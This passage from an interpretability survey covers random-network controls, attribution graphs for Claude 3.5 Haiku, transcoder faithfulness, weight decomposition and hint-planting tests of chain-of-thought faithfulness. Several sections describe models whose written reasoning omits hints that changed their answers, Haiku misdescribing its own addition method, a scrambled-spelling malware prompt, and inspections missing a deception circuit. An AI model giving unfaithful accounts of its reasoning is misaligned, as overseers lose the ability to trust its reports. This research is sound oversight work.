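The sentiment result does not prove that BERT's layers add nothing, because the test may have missed a real difference, and the later layers showed a clear upward trend relative to the randomised networks. Much of the information about parts of speech is already in the word embeddings and survives a pass through random layers.

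The third experiment kept Pythia's trained embeddings and randomised only the layers after them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end, while the trained layers preserved the information slightly better. This comparison isolates what the later layers contribute. Randomising the embeddings too would have measured the effect of training as a whole, so an investigator has to say which parts were randomised.

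The same concern applies to features that researchers discover without labels. *The Dead Salmons* reports that Heap and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights and still obtained features that seemed interpretable. These transformers had not learned any concepts, so the features may only reflect regularities in the text. Interpretable features from a trained model are therefore weak evidence about what it has learned, unless they differ measurably from those of a random model.

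Results from other methods also need a measure of uncertainty. Interchange accuracy, for example, usually depends on a random sample of input pairs and a partly random search for the map, but researchers tend to report a single number. *The Dead Salmons* recommends repeating the analysis with different samples, random seeds and settings, and reporting the range of resulting explanations. This need not take much compute for a large model, since investigators can reuse stored activations and some random controls need at most one forward pass.

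Neither remedy resolves the XOR case. The researchers could test every input combination, so the multiple explanations did not come from a small sample. Comparison with a random network can show that a method finds structure where there is none, but the trained network does compute XOR. The comparison cannot show which of several explanations is right when they all fit. Méloux and colleagues also found multiple explanations for random, untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate.

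### Does there have to be only one explanation?

Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers expect explanations to be unique partly because people tend to prefer a single coherent account. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend the expectation on philosophical grounds. They hold that a trained network contains an "ur-explanation", an idealised account of its behaviour on a range of inputs in terms of the structures it has learned. They argue that this account is unique, and they call an explanation faithful to the extent that it matches the ur-explanation.

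Their case draws on the same miracle argument they use to link successful predictions to faithfulness. They also apply it to the network itself, reasoning that its internal representations must roughly correspond to things in the world, because otherwise the network could not do so well on new data.

The XOR network makes it awkward to apply the argument to explanations. Success is good evidence of truth only if false explanations rarely succeed, and here thousands of incompatible explanations pass every test perfectly. If at most one of them is true, passing the tests is no miracle. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could reply that their argument concerns networks that generalise to new data, and that a network with four possible inputs barely needs to generalise. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may be different, but insist that someone would have to show why the problem disappears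 at scale.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of faithfulness, which compares activations, would remove some of the rival explanations. An account that gives the first-layer neuron's three activation levels meets the definition better than one that gives only which side of a threshold the activation is on. If the definition required every exact value, only the complete trace of the computation would meet it. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi also let the right level of precision depend on the purpose, so a useful summary of the unique ur-explanation need not itself be unique. *The Dead Salmons* points out that even someone who believes in one true algorithm still needs evidence that singles it out.

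On a pragmatic view, having several explanations is acceptable as long as each one lets people predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues consider this view respectable and find it in the reply by Wu, Geiger and colleagues to Makelov's illusion argument. That reply defended directions found by DAS, arguing in part that they still predict and change the model's behaviour. If the only purpose is to predict the XOR network's outputs, any of the 85 perfect circuits will do.

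Control is more demanding. In the network with nodes A and B, someone who believes that A alone produces the behaviour might set A to 0 to switch it off, but nothing would change. In the second XOR network, explanations that use either location for a OR b correctly predict what happens when an investigator swaps the value of one neuron. But the test examines only one variable at a time, so it doesn't show what happens when both neurons are changed together. The pragmatic view therefore still requires a list of the predictions and interventions that matter, and explanations are interchangeable only for the items on that list. *The Dead Salmons*, which takes a pragmatic position, adds that a practical benchmark needs random controls as much as any other test.

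Pluralists in the philosophy of science hold that several explanations of the same thing can be true when they serve different purposes or describe it at different levels. For example, we can explain a chess move by the player's plan or by the movement of the player's arm. Méloux and colleagues tried to exclude this harmless variety. All their explanations concern the same behaviour of the same network, come from the same search strategy and use the same vocabulary of logic gates.

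Pluralism still explains part of the findings. The two readings of a three-level neuron are compatible, and two logically equivalent formulas hardly conflict when they assign the same information to the same neurons. More abstractly, one could say that the small circuit's first layer responds to how many inputs are 1 and its later layers check whether the number is exactly one. That description is true under either threshold but too general to predict the effect of every intervention.

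Claims about location are harder to reconcile. The claim that one neuron alone supplies a OR b conflicts with the claim that a different neuron alone does, because both are at the same level and answer the same question. Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions, so no experiment can distinguish them. With a neural network, investigators can at least change both neurons at once and see which claim, if either, predicts the result.

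## Replacement models and attribution graphs in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Commercial language models have too many circuits for a computer to check each one, as it can in a network with six hidden neurons. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, instead trained a more readable substitute for part of a language model and traced how the substitute arrived at particular answers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and tests it, mainly on a research model with 18 layers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from October 2024.

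The resulting explanations describe internal values and the steps between them, as a mechanistic explanation should. But many of these values belong to the replacement model, so the explanations are also partly proxies, and it takes further tests to find out whether they are true of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### From transcoder to attribution graph

Single neurons are hard to interpret because most of them respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation, known as superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many neurons. A transcoder is a sparse substitute for an MLP. It learns to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct its own input. The transcoder does this with many units called features, only a few of which are active at a time.

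Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For layer ℓ, it computes

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = W_dec(1→ℓ) a(1) + W_dec(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream, a(ℓ) the feature activations and ŷ(ℓ) the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU returns its input if it exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. Training minimises the squared difference between ŷ(ℓ) and the real MLP output, summed over the layers, plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which 235 were active per token on average.

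To explain one answer, the researchers take these steps:

1. They put the transcoder in place of all the MLPs, which gives a replacement model.
2. They run the original model on the prompt and copy its attention weights and the divisors of its normalisation steps. The replacement model uses these copies as constants.
3. They add an error term wherever the transcoder's prediction differs from the real MLP output. The result is a local replacement model, whose activations and output scores match the original's exactly on this prompt.
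4. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to every later feature and to the output. These contributions are the edges of the attribution graph. Its nodes are the features, the token embeddings, the error terms and the output scores.
5. They prune the graph.

The contributions are easy to calculate because the only nonlinear step left is each feature's threshold. An edge is the activation of the earlier feature times a fixed weight, and a feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edges. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a feature for saying "Austin" receives input from a "Texas" feature with activation 2 and weight 0.6, a "say a capital" feature with activation 3 and weight 0.5, and an error term that adds 0.3. The total is 1.2 + 1.5 + 0.3 = 3. In the graph, 40% of this feature's input comes from "Texas", 50% from "say a capital" and 10% from the error term, which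 is unexplained.

For pruning, the researchers collect these shares in a matrix A, using absolute values. The entries of A² give the strength of all two-step paths between nodes, so the matrix

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

gives the influence of each node on every other along paths of any length. They keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges, but often still hundreds of nodes, so they group features with similar roles by hand.

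### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then name the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate features for saying the name of a capital. The "Texas" features and the features for saying a capital then activate features for saying "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Haiku reasons in two steps here, although they also found a shortcut operating alongside those steps.

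They tested this conclusion in Haiku itself, not in the replacement model. They inhibited a group of features by setting its activations to a negative multiple of their original values. Inhibiting "Dallas" reduced the activation of "Texas" but hardly affected "say a capital", and Haiku named the capitals of other states. Inhibiting "capital" reduced "say a capital" but hardly affected "Texas". When they inhibited "say a capital", Haiku continued with words that were not capitals.

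The researchers also made a graph for the same sentence with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas", and found "California" features where the "Texas" features had been. When they inhibited the "Texas" features and activated the "California" features on the Dallas prompt, Haiku answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not produce this answer, because the prompt still mentioned only Dallas. As with the edited Othello boards, the result was probably too specific to be a side effect of disrupting the model. In similar swaps where the new features did not represent a US state, the researchers had to activate those features more strongly.

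The researchers labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of any intervention, which makes it less likely that they fitted their explanation to the results. But they chose the example because it worked, and they report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### How closely the stand-in matches the model

Ameisen and colleagues used several measures of how closely the replacement model matches the original. One is reconstruction error, which is the transcoder's squared error relative to the size of the MLP outputs.

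| Measurement | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Same most likely next token, without error terms or frozen attention | 18-layer | 50% |
| Reconstruction error of the largest transcoder | 18-layer | about 11.5% |
| Reconstruction error of the largest transcoder | Haiku | 21.7% |
| Inputs to important nodes that do not come from error terms, in one example graph | 18-layer | 80% |
| Influence on the output that goes back to the prompt's tokens, in the same graph | 18-layer | 61% |
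| Similarity of perturbation effects one layer later (cosine) | 18-layer | about 0.8 |

Only the first figure tests the replacement model without help from the original. The test used prompts on which the 18-layer model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so agreement would probably be higher on ordinary text, which includes many easy tokens. Still, the replacement model often gives a different answer from the original when it runs alone. The local replacement model always matches the original's output on the prompt it was built for, but only because the error terms force it to, so the match is no evidence that its steps are the same as the original's.

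Errors accumulate along the paths in the example graph. Error terms supply 20% of the inputs to its important nodes, but 39% of the influence on the output starts at an error term and cannot be traced further back. For a graph made with separate transcoders for each layer, the figures are 22% and 63%. The cross-layer version does better partly because its paths are shorter. On another prompt, its average path had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for the per-layer version.

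To test the edges, the researchers ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and recorded how much each later feature changed. The rank correlation between the influence predicted by the graph and the measured change was 0.72. This is fairly good agreement, but the comparison left out the sign of each effect, and some of the agreement between directly connected features follows automatically from how the researchers intervened.

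They then tested the local replacement model as a whole by changing a feature in both it and the original model and comparing the effects on the following layers. After one layer, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The differences grew with each layer. The direction of the effects drifted gradually, but their size sometimes became completely wrong, perhaps because the local replacement model keeps its normalisation divisors fixed.

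Larger transcoders reconstructed the MLP outputs better, but their responses to perturbations matched the model's slightly less well in direction and much less well in size. Training a larger replacement on the same values can therefore improve the fit without making its steps more like the model's.

### What an intervention in Claude can confirm

One could answer the charge that attribution graphs are proxies by arguing that the researchers use them only to form hypotheses, which they then test in the original model. The "Sacramento" result is a fact about Haiku, regardless of how the researchers arrived at the experiment.

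How much such an experiment confirms depends on which effect the researchers measure. When they change a feature, they hold the MLP outputs fixed up to a chosen layer and keep the attention weights fixed. Up to that layer, the change can travel only through the linear steps they used to calculate the edges, so if the graph has an edge from feature A to feature B in that layer, changing A must change B as predicted. Ameisen and colleagues point out that only the knock-on effects are a real test, such as whether the change in B goes on to affect a later feature C and the answer. Lindsey and colleagues consider effects on the model's output the most important evidence.

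The interventions are also coarse. The researchers usually change a whole group of features, check whether the effects go in the right direction, and use the layer at which the intervention works best. Setting features to zero often has too little effect, so they multiply the features' activations by negative numbers instead. When they add a feature, they often activate it far more strongly than it would be in a normal run. They suspect that their features capture only part of the mechanism. Strong edits along a learned direction could also activate a pathway that the model does not normally use, a risk that Makelov and colleagues described.

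The swap is therefore good evidence that Haiku has a direction for the state and that this direction affects which capital it names. It is much weaker evidence that the "Texas" features get their values through the steps in the graph, and it does not measure how much the two-step route contributes compared with the shortcut.

The cross-layer design can misrepresent the steps in a model's computation. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph made with single-layer transcoders contained a path of seven "Copenhagen" features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder merged them into features in the first layer. This made the graph easier to read, but the single-layer graph also contained "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features that activated each other in turn, and the cross-layer graph cannot show this kind of interaction. Ameisen and colleagues say that if the interaction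 happens in the model, the cross-layer graph is mechanistically unfaithful.

### A transcoder that memorises

A transcoder can reproduce its training data perfectly and still compute the wrong function. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives a small example, which he presents as preliminary. The model to be explained returns the absolute value of each entry of its input:

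yᵢ = |xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

Most entries are 0, and the rest are random numbers between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this model learned almost exactly the right features, one for positive and one for negative values of each entry. Olah then made 5% of the training inputs identical, with 1 in the first three entries and 0 in all the others. The transcoder now learned an extra feature that responded to this input and produced the whole output for it. The features for the first three entries shifted so that they were no longer active on the repeated input.

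The original model processes this input like any other, so the extra feature describes a step that does not exist. It formed because the training penalises active features, and one special feature incurs a smaller penalty than three ordinary ones. Olah found that the amount of memorisation depended on the product of the input's repetition frequency and the penalty's strength.

To illustrate the error in a simplified case, suppose there are only three entries and the memorising feature, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), writes its value to all three outputs. No other feature is active nearby.

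| Input | True output | Transcoder output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) |

The transcoder is exact on (1, 1, 1), so an attribution graph for this input would need no error terms. But the graph would show the first output depending equally on all three entries, while in the model it depends only on the first entry.

The mistake is visible in the Jacobian, the table of rates at which each output changes with each input. At (1, 1, 1), the two Jacobians are

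| | Model | | | Transcoder | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
| y₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| y₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| y₃ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Olah therefore added a penalty for the squared difference between the Jacobians, which is 6 in this illustration. Comparing whole Jacobians takes a lot of compute in a large model, so he estimated the difference from their effects on random vectors. This Jacobian matching removed the memorising feature, although the features for the repeated entries remained slightly distorted.

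The Jacobian is informative because, in a layer of ReLU neurons, it is the sum over active neurons of each neuron's input weights times its output weights. It depends on which neurons are active together on an input, but not on arbitrary details such as their order. However, a transcoder can match the Jacobian artificially by learning features with large weights that are barely active, since these change the Jacobian but incur little penalty. Olah also doubts that a perfect match is desirable. If a concept is spread over ten neurons that also represent other things, the Jacobian will include small effects from those other things, which a good explanation should leave out.

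Jacobian matching also cannot distinguish two methods with the same gradients, such as the flag program and the difference program. Olah argues that a transcoder has less room to diverge from the model's method, because it must predict the correct residual stream after every layer using only one nonlinear step. Two sorting algorithms that had to have the same memory contents after every step would probably be the same algorithm.

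### Checking transcoders against the layers they imitate

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 publicly available transcoders for language models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. They found that agreement with the MLP's Jacobian is concentrated in an unexpected group of features that closely copy single neurons, which they call neuron features. The input and output weights of a neuron feature both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 to those of one neuron. In the late layers of the largest Gemma model, neuron features made up 37.1% of the features but 82.8% of all activations.

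Neuron features matched the MLP's Jacobian much better than the other features did. They were also more likely to reappear when the researchers trained a second transcoder from a different random start. With 32,000 features, 9,800 had a close match in the second transcoder, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. With a million features, 22,000 had a close match, and 10,500 of those were neuron features. So in very large transcoders, many of the features that reappear are not copies of neurons.

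The researchers also used the neurons as a stand-in, keeping only the most active ones for each token and training a linear map to correct the result. This reproduced the MLP outputs less accurately than transcoders did, but kept the model's final predictions closer to the original. Some of what transcoders learn therefore improves the reconstruction without affecting what the model does. Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons worse than transcoders on every measure, but they had not trained a correction. Like transcoders, the correction is learned, so this stand-in is not made entirely of the network's own parts.

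These results suggest that some transcoder features are not parts of the model, but the others could still be real. Olah's argument implies that some mismatch with the Jacobian should be normal under superposition. Transcoders also represent things that no single neuron does. In a search for features that respond to particular two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded to the right phrase 75.6% of the time, and the best neuron almost never did. The transcoders in the study imitate single layers, so cross-layer transcoders might give different results.

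*Sparse Transformer* (2026) tests transcoders on a model whose MLP computation is known by construction, because each output is the sum of a few vectors, one for each active neuron. A transcoder's learned vectors had a 52.6% higher cosine similarity to the true ones than a sparse autoencoder's did. This supports imitating the computation instead of just its result, at least in a model built to have sparse MLPs.

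### Replacing some of the layers

Another way to test a stand-in is to connect it to the original halfway through. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, compared a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with a version trained to write out long chains of reasoning. At each of the 28 layers, they kept the MLP of the mathematics model and trained a small transcoder, or adapter, to supply the difference:

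MLP of mathematics model + adapter ≈ MLP of reasoning model

The attention layers came from the reasoning model. With the adapters, the most likely next token differed from the reasoning model's at 9.2% to 13.6% of positions, depending on how many features were active, compared with 28.5% without the adapters. When the researchers instead trained the MLPs themselves to imitate the reasoning model, which was meant to show the best result possible with their data, the figure was 8.5%.

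To check whether the replacement layers also matched the original model internally, they measured the error in the residual stream at each layer. They also replaced only the first k layers, only the last k, or only layer k, and measured how much the output probabilities changed. If late adapters had been correcting the mistakes of early ones, replacing all the layers would have worked well, but replacing only some would have failed. Instead, every partial replacement changed the output less than replacing all the layers did.

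The adapters had been trained to pass such a test. One part of their training, the bridging loss, passes the activations of one model through the remaining layers of the other and penalises differences in the output. When the researchers left it out, the error in the residual stream stayed low, but partial replacement gave much worse results. Small errors in the activations can therefore have large effects if they lie in directions that later layers respond to. A low reconstruction error is not enough to show that a stand-in's layers could replace the original ones.

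Even partial replacement tests only a small sample of the 2²⁸, or about 268 million, ways to choose which of the 28 layers to replace. The test also compares whole layers, so it can't show that an individual feature corresponds to anything in the model. Hu and colleagues checked for such a correspondence in the original reasoning model for one behaviour. They traced hesitation words such as "wait" to 2.4% of the adapter features. Suppressing these features in the original model made its answers shorter, with only a slight loss of accuracy.

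Many applications have weaker support. For example, *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 of the MLPs it modelled in an image generator with transcoders, without error terms. On 512 prompts, the resulting images were qualitatively the same but not identical. This is evidence of behavioural faithfulness, and the paper treats it as sufficient for circuit analysis.

### What a stand-in can miss

A proxy can lack features and circuits that the original model has, or contain extra ones. Barez and colleagues call this the proxy fidelity problem. In their example, a safety inspection finds no circuit for deception in a replacement model, but the original model could still contain one because the two can produce the same output in different ways.

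Investigators can test a mechanism by changing the original model, but they only know what to change if the mechanism appears in the replacement model. Attribution graphs have at least three known gaps where a mechanism could be missed.

When someone used scrambled spelling ("TAhT SEaRChEs") to ask Haiku to write malware, it refused. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace where the refusal came from. A transcoder trained on ordinary text handles unusual inputs poorly, but these inputs may matter most in a safety inspection.

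Attribution graphs show only active features. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and it answers questions about Michael Jordan partly because other features suppress these. The researchers found this suppression by comparing his name with an invented one, "Michael Batkin". A graph for the Jordan prompt alone would not include the suppressed features.

The attribution graphs take the attention weights as given. When Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", the graph attributes the prediction to the earlier "Sally". It leaves out the interesting part, which is why the model attended to that word.

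Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, partly closed the last gap. If features with activations aᵢ and directions fᵢ make up the residual stream at the query position, and features with activations bⱼ and directions gⱼ make it up at the key position, the attention score before the softmax is

Σ aᵢ bⱼ (fᵢ · W gⱼ) + terms for biases and errors

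where W combines the head's query and key matrices and the sum runs over all pairs of features. An investigator can then list the pairs that contribute most. In the "Sally" example, features for the name of an aunt or uncle were important on the key side. When the researchers turned these features down, only in the keys of the relevant heads, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts.

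The method uses sparse autoencoders on the residual stream instead of transcoders to track which heads carry which information. As a result, the contributions that pass through MLPs are no longer linear, so they may hold only for a narrow range of inputs. The method also explains individual attention scores better than it explains the competition between positions that the softmax creates.

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, describe a case in which it would be a mistake to infer a missing ability from a missing circuit. They studied language models that store facts from conversations, decide whether to update them, and use them to answer questions later. To test a circuit, they ablated its ten main transcoder features and, for comparison, random features in the same layers. The table shows how much more ablating the circuit's features changed the probability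 of the model's own prediction.

| Task | Qwen-3 0.6B | Qwen-3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Extract facts | 0.004 | 0.224 |
| Decide whether to update | 0.259 | 0.172 |
| Answer from stored facts | 0.012 | 0.142 |

In the smallest model, the ablation effects for extracting facts and answering were indistinguishable from zero. Yet this model answered 34% of the questions correctly, and Mao and colleagues traced only correct answers, so some part of the model must have computed them. The replacement model's most likely token matched the original's 98.7% of the time, but this agreement did not show where the computation happened. Mao and colleagues define "no detectable signal" as no detectable contribution within the MLP pathway they traced, with attention held fixed, so the computation could lie outside that pathway. It could also be spread across too many features for ablating ten to have a detectable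 effect. In the 8B model, the effect for extracting facts rose from 0.224 to 0.358 when they ablated 100 features instead of ten.

Barez and colleagues recommend stating such coverage explicitly. For instance, an inspector should report that there was no deception circuit among the nodes and edges with the top 10% of attribution scores, not that none exists. To improve the proxies, they suggest treating the replacement model as a proposed algorithmic explanation of the original and comparing the two with interchange interventions. Researchers could also train the proxy to pass these comparisons. A theorem limiting how much the proxy's internal computation can differ from the original's at a given reconstruction error would also help, but nobody has one yet.

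### Taking the weights themselves apart

Other researchers avoid a stand-in by dividing up the network's own weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

The remainder Δ ensures that the parts always add up to the original weights, but there are many ways to write a matrix as such a sum. For example, the matrix that returns any pair (x, y) unchanged can be split into one part that copies x and another that copies y. It can also be split into one part that returns the average of x and y in both places, and another that returns (x − y)/2 in the first place and its negative in the second. On the input (1, 0), only one part of the first split is needed, because the part that copies y returns zero. Both parts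 of the second split are needed, since (½, ½) + (½, −½) = (1, 0).

The method, called VPD, therefore looks for a division in which each input needs as few parts as possible. Removing the other parts, wholly or partly and in any combination, must also leave the output unchanged. This is stricter than a single ablation that removes them all at once. If two unneeded parts contribute 5 and −5, removing both changes nothing, but removing one changes the result by 5. An earlier version tested random combinations, which can miss such cases. VPD searches for the combination that changes the output most and trains the parts so that the output stays the same even then.

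Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They report that it balances the number of active parts against accuracy better than single-layer or cross-layer transcoders do. VPD also works on attention layers, which transcoders leave unchanged. They found parts that spread over several heads and together detect phrases such as "it is". They also edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions, and got the results they expected. These are the developers' own comparisons on a very small model, and searching for the worst combination only approximates testing every combination.

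Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, agree that the weights alone do not determine a unique way to divide them. Their method, ASPD, also divides the activations and ties each part of the weights to the activation features it reads or writes. They applied it to Qwen-3-8B, which is more than a hundred times larger than the VPD model, and used it to recover mechanisms of the IOI circuit. The division of the weights therefore depends on a further assumption, that the method has found the right features in the activations.

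Another approach is to train a network that is easier to interpret. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes transformers trained with most of their weights forced to be exactly zero. For a set of simple tasks, their circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted text about equally well, and were both sufficient and necessary in ablation tests. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained individually, a much larger fraction than in dense models.

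These methods offer different guarantees:

| Method | What it explains | What holds by construction | What still needs testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution graph with error terms | One answer of an existing model | Activations and outputs match on that prompt | Whether changes spread through the model as predicted |
| VPD | The weights of an existing model | The parts add up to the weights | Whether unneeded parts can be removed in every combination, and whether another division would do as well |
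| ASPD | The weights of an existing model | Each part belongs to activation features that it reads or writes | Whether these features are the right ones |
| Weight-sparse training | A model trained for the purpose | Circuits consist of the model's own few weights | Whether the circuit is complete, and whether ordinary models work the same way |

Weight decomposition rules out one error that transcoders are prone to. Its parts must add up to the same function as the network's, so the description could include a memorising feature like Olah's only if other parts cancelled its effect. Removing those other parts would then change the output, so the test with the most damaging ablation would expose the feature. It is still an open question whether the division is unique, as it was for the XOR network.

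A weight-sparse network avoids the problem of a stand-in only if it is itself the network people want to understand. To apply the method to an existing dense model, the 2025 paper proposes training a sparse model together with linear maps, called bridges, that translate between the activations of the two. Any mixture of sparse and dense layers should then still predict text well. The sparse model becomes a stand-in for the dense one, and the bridges serve the same purpose as the partial replacements of Hu and colleagues, who took their bridging loss from this work.

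## Explanations in words: a model's own account and text decoded from its activations

The reader of an attribution graph has to label and group hundreds of features. A explanation in sentences would be easier to use, and a language model will give one if asked how it got its answer. Researchers can also train a second model to translate activations into sentences. In both cases a further computation produces the text, which can describe processing that never happened or omit processing that did.

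### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues compared a model's own account with an internal one. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the attribution graph for the answer shows two paths that run in parallel:

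- On the approximate path, features for adding something near 57 activate a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. This activates a feature for sums near 92.
- On the exact path, features for a number ending in 9 activate a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. This activates a feature for sums ending in 5.

The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The estimate is off by 3, but any error below 5 still gives the right answer, because numbers with the same last digit are 10 apart.

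To label these features, the researchers recorded how active each one was on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They then found that the feature for 6 and 9 was also active in texts that contain no explicit sum, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded, gives the year of publication, 1995.

Lindsey and colleagues intervened on the feature in this citation. Suppressing it had only a weak direct effect on the output, but it changed the features for the sum enough to change the predicted year. Replacing it with the feature for 9 and 9 changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998, as expected, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. Because the effect was indirect, it is good evidence for the exact path but weaker evidence for the approximate one.

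Haiku's account was right that the last digits matter, but the graph contains no recognisable carrying, and Haiku did not mention the estimate. The researchers also computed a graph for the conversation in which Haiku gave its explanation and found the same features as for the bare sum, so a change of method between the two prompts did not cause the mismatch. They suggest that a model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learns to add through a separate process that gives it no insight into its own method.

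The internal account is indirect because its features belong to a replacement model, and the error terms or attention layers could contain a carrying step that the graph doesn't show. But an experiment confirmed a prediction about Haiku based on the graph, while the only evidence for the carrying explanation is that Haiku wrote it.

A model's self-explanation can also match an internal step that affected its answer. In another example, Haiku had to choose one more symptom to ask about for a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, a headache and pain in the upper abdomen. It chose visual disturbances and explained that the case suggested preeclampsia, a complication of pregnancy. The prompt did not contain that word, but features for preeclampsia were active before Haiku answered. When the researchers inhibited those features, Haiku instead asked about decreased appetite, a symptom of the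 gallbladder disorders it had also represented.

### Planting a hint

Haiku explained its sum after answering, so the explanation cannot have influenced the answer. Chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, can influence the answer because the model reads its own earlier tokens. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) reviews the experiments that test whether such text is faithful.

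Turpin and colleagues (2023) planted hints in multiple-choice questions by either suggesting an answer or showing the model several solved examples in which the answer was always A. In this test, the model's written reasoning counts as unfaithful if the hint changes its answer and the reasoning does not mention the hint. In a simplified illustration by Parcalabescu and Frank, a model correctly works out that 3! is 6. When the user suggests the option 3, the model writes "3! = 3" and chooses that option without mentioning the suggestion.

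*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) cites this study and a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic. In both studies, models acted on hints that their reasoning never mentioned.

Lanham and colleagues (2023) changed the written reasoning instead of the question. They cut it short, inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there, reworded the beginning, or replaced all of it with dots. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have needed the steps it wrote. Parcalabescu and Frank point out that chain of thought improved accuracy only slightly in these experiments, so a model that ignored a mistake may have worked out the answer directly from the question. The test is more informative on problems that the model can't solve without written reasoning.

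Atanasova and colleagues (2023) tested explanations that models gave after answering. In one test, they inserted words that changed the answer and checked whether the new explanation mentioned them. In another, they turned the reasons in an explanation into a new input and checked whether the model gave the same answer, as it should if those reasons were sufficient. In the second test, up to 14% of explanations counted as unfaithful on one dataset and up to 40% on another. The first test's results did not differ as much between these datasets. The rules for building the second test's inputs were specific to each dataset, which may explain part of the difference.

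### Consistency between outputs

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that these tests all measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness, because they only compare some of a model's outputs with others. A faithful explanation should be consistent with the model's answers, but an unfaithful one can be too, since the model might use different parameters to answer and to explain.

The difference program shows how this can happen. Suppose someone adds a line to it that prints "I checked which number was larger and returned that one." This sentence is false because it describes the flag program, but it fits the output for every pair of numbers and mentions every input that matters, so no planted hint could expose it. Haiku's account of 36 + 59 is similar, because the schoolbook method gives the same answer as Haiku on every sum Haiku gets right and depends on the same digits.

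The objection has less force when an explanation fails a test. If removing a hint changes the answer, the hint helped cause the answer, whatever happened inside the model, and reasoning that omits the hint is at best incomplete. Parcalabescu and Frank reply that we should not expect a model to mention a hint it does not recognise as a hint. This defends the model against the charge of concealment, but the explanation still omits a cause of the answer. Hint tests can therefore refute a written explanation, but passing them does not confirm the steps it describes.

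Parcalabescu and Frank ran the existing tests on the same 11 open models and five tasks, and the results differed widely between tests. They also proposed their own measure, CC-SHAP, which doesn't require editing the prompt. It calculates each input token's Shapley value for the answer and for the explanation, then compares the two sets of values. If the word "not" contributes a lot to the answer but almost nothing to the explanation, the score falls. Chat models were more self-consistent than their base models, both by CC-SHAP and by the other tests. The results didn't establish whether model size affects self-consistency.

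Parcalabescu and Frank claim only that CC-SHAP is a small step closer to the model's internals. Since Shapley values depend only on outputs, an explanation could rely on the right input words in the right proportions and still describe the wrong steps.

### Translating an activation into English

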